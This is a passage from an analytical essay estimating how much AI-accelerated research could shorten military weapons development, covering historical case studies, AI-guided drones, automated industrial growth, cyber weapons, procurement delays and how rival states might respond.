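| Laser-guided bomb | 84 | 0.14 to 0.43 | 73 to 52 |

The savings range from 4 per cent, on the low estimate for the bomb, to 69 per cent, on the high estimate for radar. Someone else reading the same records could reasonably estimate any of these savings to be several months larger or smaller.

The high estimates are almost certainly too high. The atomic bomb took 32 months from demonstration to first use. If 31 of those months were research, AI that did the research ten times faster would have cut the total to about four months, but the electromagnetic plant alone took 14 months to build and get running. The low estimate for the bomb is probably too low, because better research might also have produced plants that were quicker to build.

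Aschenbrenner's scenario of a century of progress in under a decade would require overall progress to be at least ten times faster. By the formula, that is possible only if the work AI cannot speed up takes less than a tenth of the total time. Even with instant research and the high estimates, radar would have arrived about 4 times faster and the other three weapons roughly 1.5 to 2.25 times faster.

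But a country could skip some generations of weapons, so progress could be faster than the formula allows for any single weapon. An army with good enough designs could build later jets without first building the early ones, though it would still need the tools and materials.

### Where the formula could mislead

The formula treats a project as a chain of separate stages, but in practice the stages overlap. Suppose a design takes 24 months and building the factory takes 30. If builders can start on the factory straight away, both are ready after 30 months, and a faster design saves no time. If they have to wait for the finished design, the project takes 54 months, and designing ten times faster cuts that to about 32.

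Faster research could help a cautious government more than one willing to gamble on building plants before their designs are finished, as the Manhattan Project did. If a design took only a couple of months, the cautious government could wait for it and still move almost as fast as the Manhattan Project.

The formula also measures time only from the demonstration, so it leaves out any time AI might save before then. Seven years passed between Frank Whittle's patent application and his first engine run, and about seven between the suggestion of laser guidance and a working laser and detector. AI might find promising ideas among old patents and papers, or work out sooner which ones are practical. This would not always have helped, because Whittle spent much of his seven years looking for money, and the British radar team went from its paper to its test in two weeks.

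A third assumption is that the weapon stays the same. AI might produce a design that needs fewer scarce materials, fewer copies or less training. Ukraine's drones offer some evidence. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that an average pilot hits the target with perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of first-person-view drones, while an elite pilot can reach 70 to 75 per cent. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres or more, the rate rises above 80 per cent, and an operator needs only about 30 minutes of training.

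If those figures are right, an average unit needs five to seven ordinary drones for each hit but only one or two guided ones. The same factory output would produce at least four times as many hits, although each drone would need extra electronics. The figures come from operators and companies, and they reflect conditions that may not last. Jamming cannot stop a drone that no longer depends on its radio link, but smoke, decoys or nets might.

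Designing around scarce materials has had mixed results. The Junkers jet engine, for example, was designed this way and wore out quickly. AI could search far more alternatives than Junkers did, but a material that looks good in a calculation would still have to withstand the heat inside a real engine.

The last assumption, that AI leaves everything except research unchanged, matters most. In the 60-month example, unlimited research speed would save only 2.4 months more than a tenfold gain. If AI also doubled the speed of the other 36 months of work, it would save another 18 months. Lavelle's proposals aim to shorten this other work. He wants the Pentagon to pay for factories that can switch quickly between designs, more test ranges, and satellite links that send data from every flight or patrol to data centres within seconds. He would also buy cheaper, short-lived weapons in steady numbers,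 so that factories stay busy and new designs can replace old ones sooner.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The estimate relies on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent to offices such as finance and legal. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing and launching the rockets.

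If AI made all research and office work free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale suggests that part of this fall could come from suppliers, because some of what a company pays them covers their own research and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. AI could make such components cheaper, but part of the price covers tests that prove they work. Lower costs would also not shorten the schedule by the same proportion.

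### Robot factories that build more factories

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast automated industry could grow. He uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Today a country cannot gain much by building extra factories, because it has no extra workers to run them. If robots did all the work, factories could make the machines and robots for the next factories, and output would compound.

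Binder calculates that such an economy could double its output in roughly a year using only the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Growth could continue for a while even if a few jobs still required people. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

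The start would be much slower. Today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four. Investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise. Arms manufacturers would compete for the same machines and workers, so the boom could delay some weapons at first unless governments gave them priority.

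Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, call this kind of growth an industrial explosion. They describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build factories.

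A commenter on a forum repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, identifies the main weakness of the estimate. The commenter argues that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". The tables record what a factory consumes, but not whether a robot can repair a jammed press or how long a new production line takes to make good parts. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineers to work out how much sooner large numbers of AI researchers could deliver particular physical technologies. The only person Epoch could think of who was doing this publicly was Binder, who had designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour.

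Automated factories could eventually remove much of the production delay for every weapon, including those not yet designed. They are unlikely to help much with weapons needed within the first two or three years after AGI, because people and existing machines would have to build the first of these factories.

### Software and cyber weapons

Software is the clearest exception to this, because a military can copy a finished program to thousands of machines at almost no cost. If a program took a year to reach its users and research made up 90 per cent of that time, making the research ten times faster would cut the total to a little over two months.

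In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon ordered its AI office to make sure that suppliers could deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). But the Pentagon's own organisation may move more slowly than the software. In the same memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave the services 30 days to hand over data catalogues that a May 2021 memo had already required.

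New software can also improve weapons that troops already have. A better program for analysing satellite images needs no new satellites, and rivals may not notice the change. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, made this point to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. He said that a new network of underwater sensors or missile interceptors, by contrast, would be visible while a country was building it.

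Cyber weapons also need no factory, but they do need access to the target. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people overestimate how easily a government can break into any network it likes, and that Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was very hard to carry out. Weisiger adds that AI has no reliable way into a system that its owners have physically disconnected from other networks. An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real target, so a commander would have to trust an untested weapon when it mattered most. Stronger AI would find more weaknesses and might build good copies of a target to practise on, but the attacker could not be sure that a copy was accurate.

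### Could slow procurement make victory cheap?

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* that delays in fielding weapons could make an AI lead more dangerous, whereas most people who stress these delays conclude that such a lead would be less dangerous than it sounds. If technology advances 30 times faster than it has recently, a military that takes three years to buy a new weapon will field equipment about 90 years out of date by the recent pace of progress. Someone without that delay might then defeat it for a hundredth of the money. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its armed forces, so defeating them might take around $10 billion.

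Davidson worries that a private company, or a small group of officials who bypass normal procurement, could afford this. No lawful buyer would compete with them, because only the military may buy such weapons and the military is slow. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* also describes American procurement as too slow to keep up with the pace at which China and Russia adapt.

The argument depends on the difference between the two sides' delays, and Davidson's example assumes the challenger has no delay. A secret group could skip the Pentagon's paperwork, but it would still have to test its weapons, build a factory and train people. Replicator, for example, missed its target even though its staff sped up the approvals. If the military needed five years and the group needed four, the difference would be one year instead of five.

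At Davidson's rate, though, even one year would be worth 30 years of ordinary progress, so this reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. The rate itself is a more serious problem, because by the speed-up formula, weapons can reach the field 30 times faster only if the steps that AI cannot speed up take less than about 3 per cent of the time. If robots and simulations had removed that much of the delay for a secret group, they could probably remove much of it for the Pentagon too, if officials allowed their use.

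Davidson's scenario is most plausible for software, cyber weapons and small drones, which need little factory space, and least plausible for weapons that need a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge, which no private group could build unnoticed. Davidson suggests automating procurement, watching more closely for secret weapons projects, or slowing technological progress until the military can keep up. As Davidson acknowledges, many people concerned about AI safety would rather delay military use of AI, so automating procurement will seem perverse to them.

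### What rivals could do in the meantime

Any delay that AI cannot remove gives other countries time to copy the weapon, find ways to counter it or attack before it is ready.

Copying becomes more attractive as research gets faster. In the 60-month example, a country with AI would finish its research in under three months and field the weapon after about 38. A rival that began at the same time without AI would take 60 months, nearly two years longer. But a rival that stole the finished design in the third month would have the same 36 months of other work left as the first country. If its factories and training were as good, it could field the weapon at about the same time, and if they were better, it could do so first. Spying on the Manhattan Project similarly saved the Soviet Union research.

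Past leads in military technology have varied a lot in length. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017) compared three of them and found that early-warning radar gave a relatively short advantage and stealth aircraft a long one. Brow looked at secrecy, industrial capacity, political rivalry and how well each country fitted the technology into its forces. Once a country has used a new weapon, its rivals at least know that such a weapon is possible.

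Countermeasures can be quicker than copies because they are often simpler. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and nets. Nikita Lalwani, who was interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, suggests that a country afraid of losing its mobile nuclear missiles could build decoys or cover roads with netting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of the research organisation RAND, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's lead in AI by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. According to another article from the Modern War Institute, leads in the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces would be "fleeting", because AI would help both sides.

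Much depends on how far behind the rival is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the possibility that very advanced AI would overwhelm a country using today's AI but not one using systems only slightly less advanced. In that case, military strength would still depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) draws a similar distinction for whole economies, between early leads that fade and those that keep reinforcing themselves. On Binder's figures, a two-year lead would mean four times the production if output doubles every year, but only about twice as much if it doubles every two years, which is closer to his estimate for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

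A rival that expected to fall that far behind might attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries already have ways to stop a competitor's bid for dominance, from covert cyberattacks on its AI systems to missile strikes on its data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter anyone from trying, much as the threat of retaliation has deterred nuclear attacks. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only until the leader had trained a sufficiently capable AI. A treaty would be hard to negotiate once one side was clearly ahead, since the leader would have little to gain from it.

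Horowitz considers an unprovoked attack very unlikely. The attacker would have to believe that AGI arrives at a single moment, that coming second is worthless, and that its spies know exactly what to hit and when. It would also be at war with a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Knowing when to strike would be especially hard. In 1949 American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but no comparable instrument could detect a breakthrough inside a data centre.

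New factories and sensor networks are much easier to see than AI research, and they take years to build. A worried rival would therefore have warning of the new weapon and something to attack. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggests that the rival's response would more likely resemble Israel's long campaign against Iran's nuclear programme in the 2000s and 2010s, which involved hacking and assassinations but no open war. A similar campaign could delay the leading country by months or years, however quickly its AI had finished the design.
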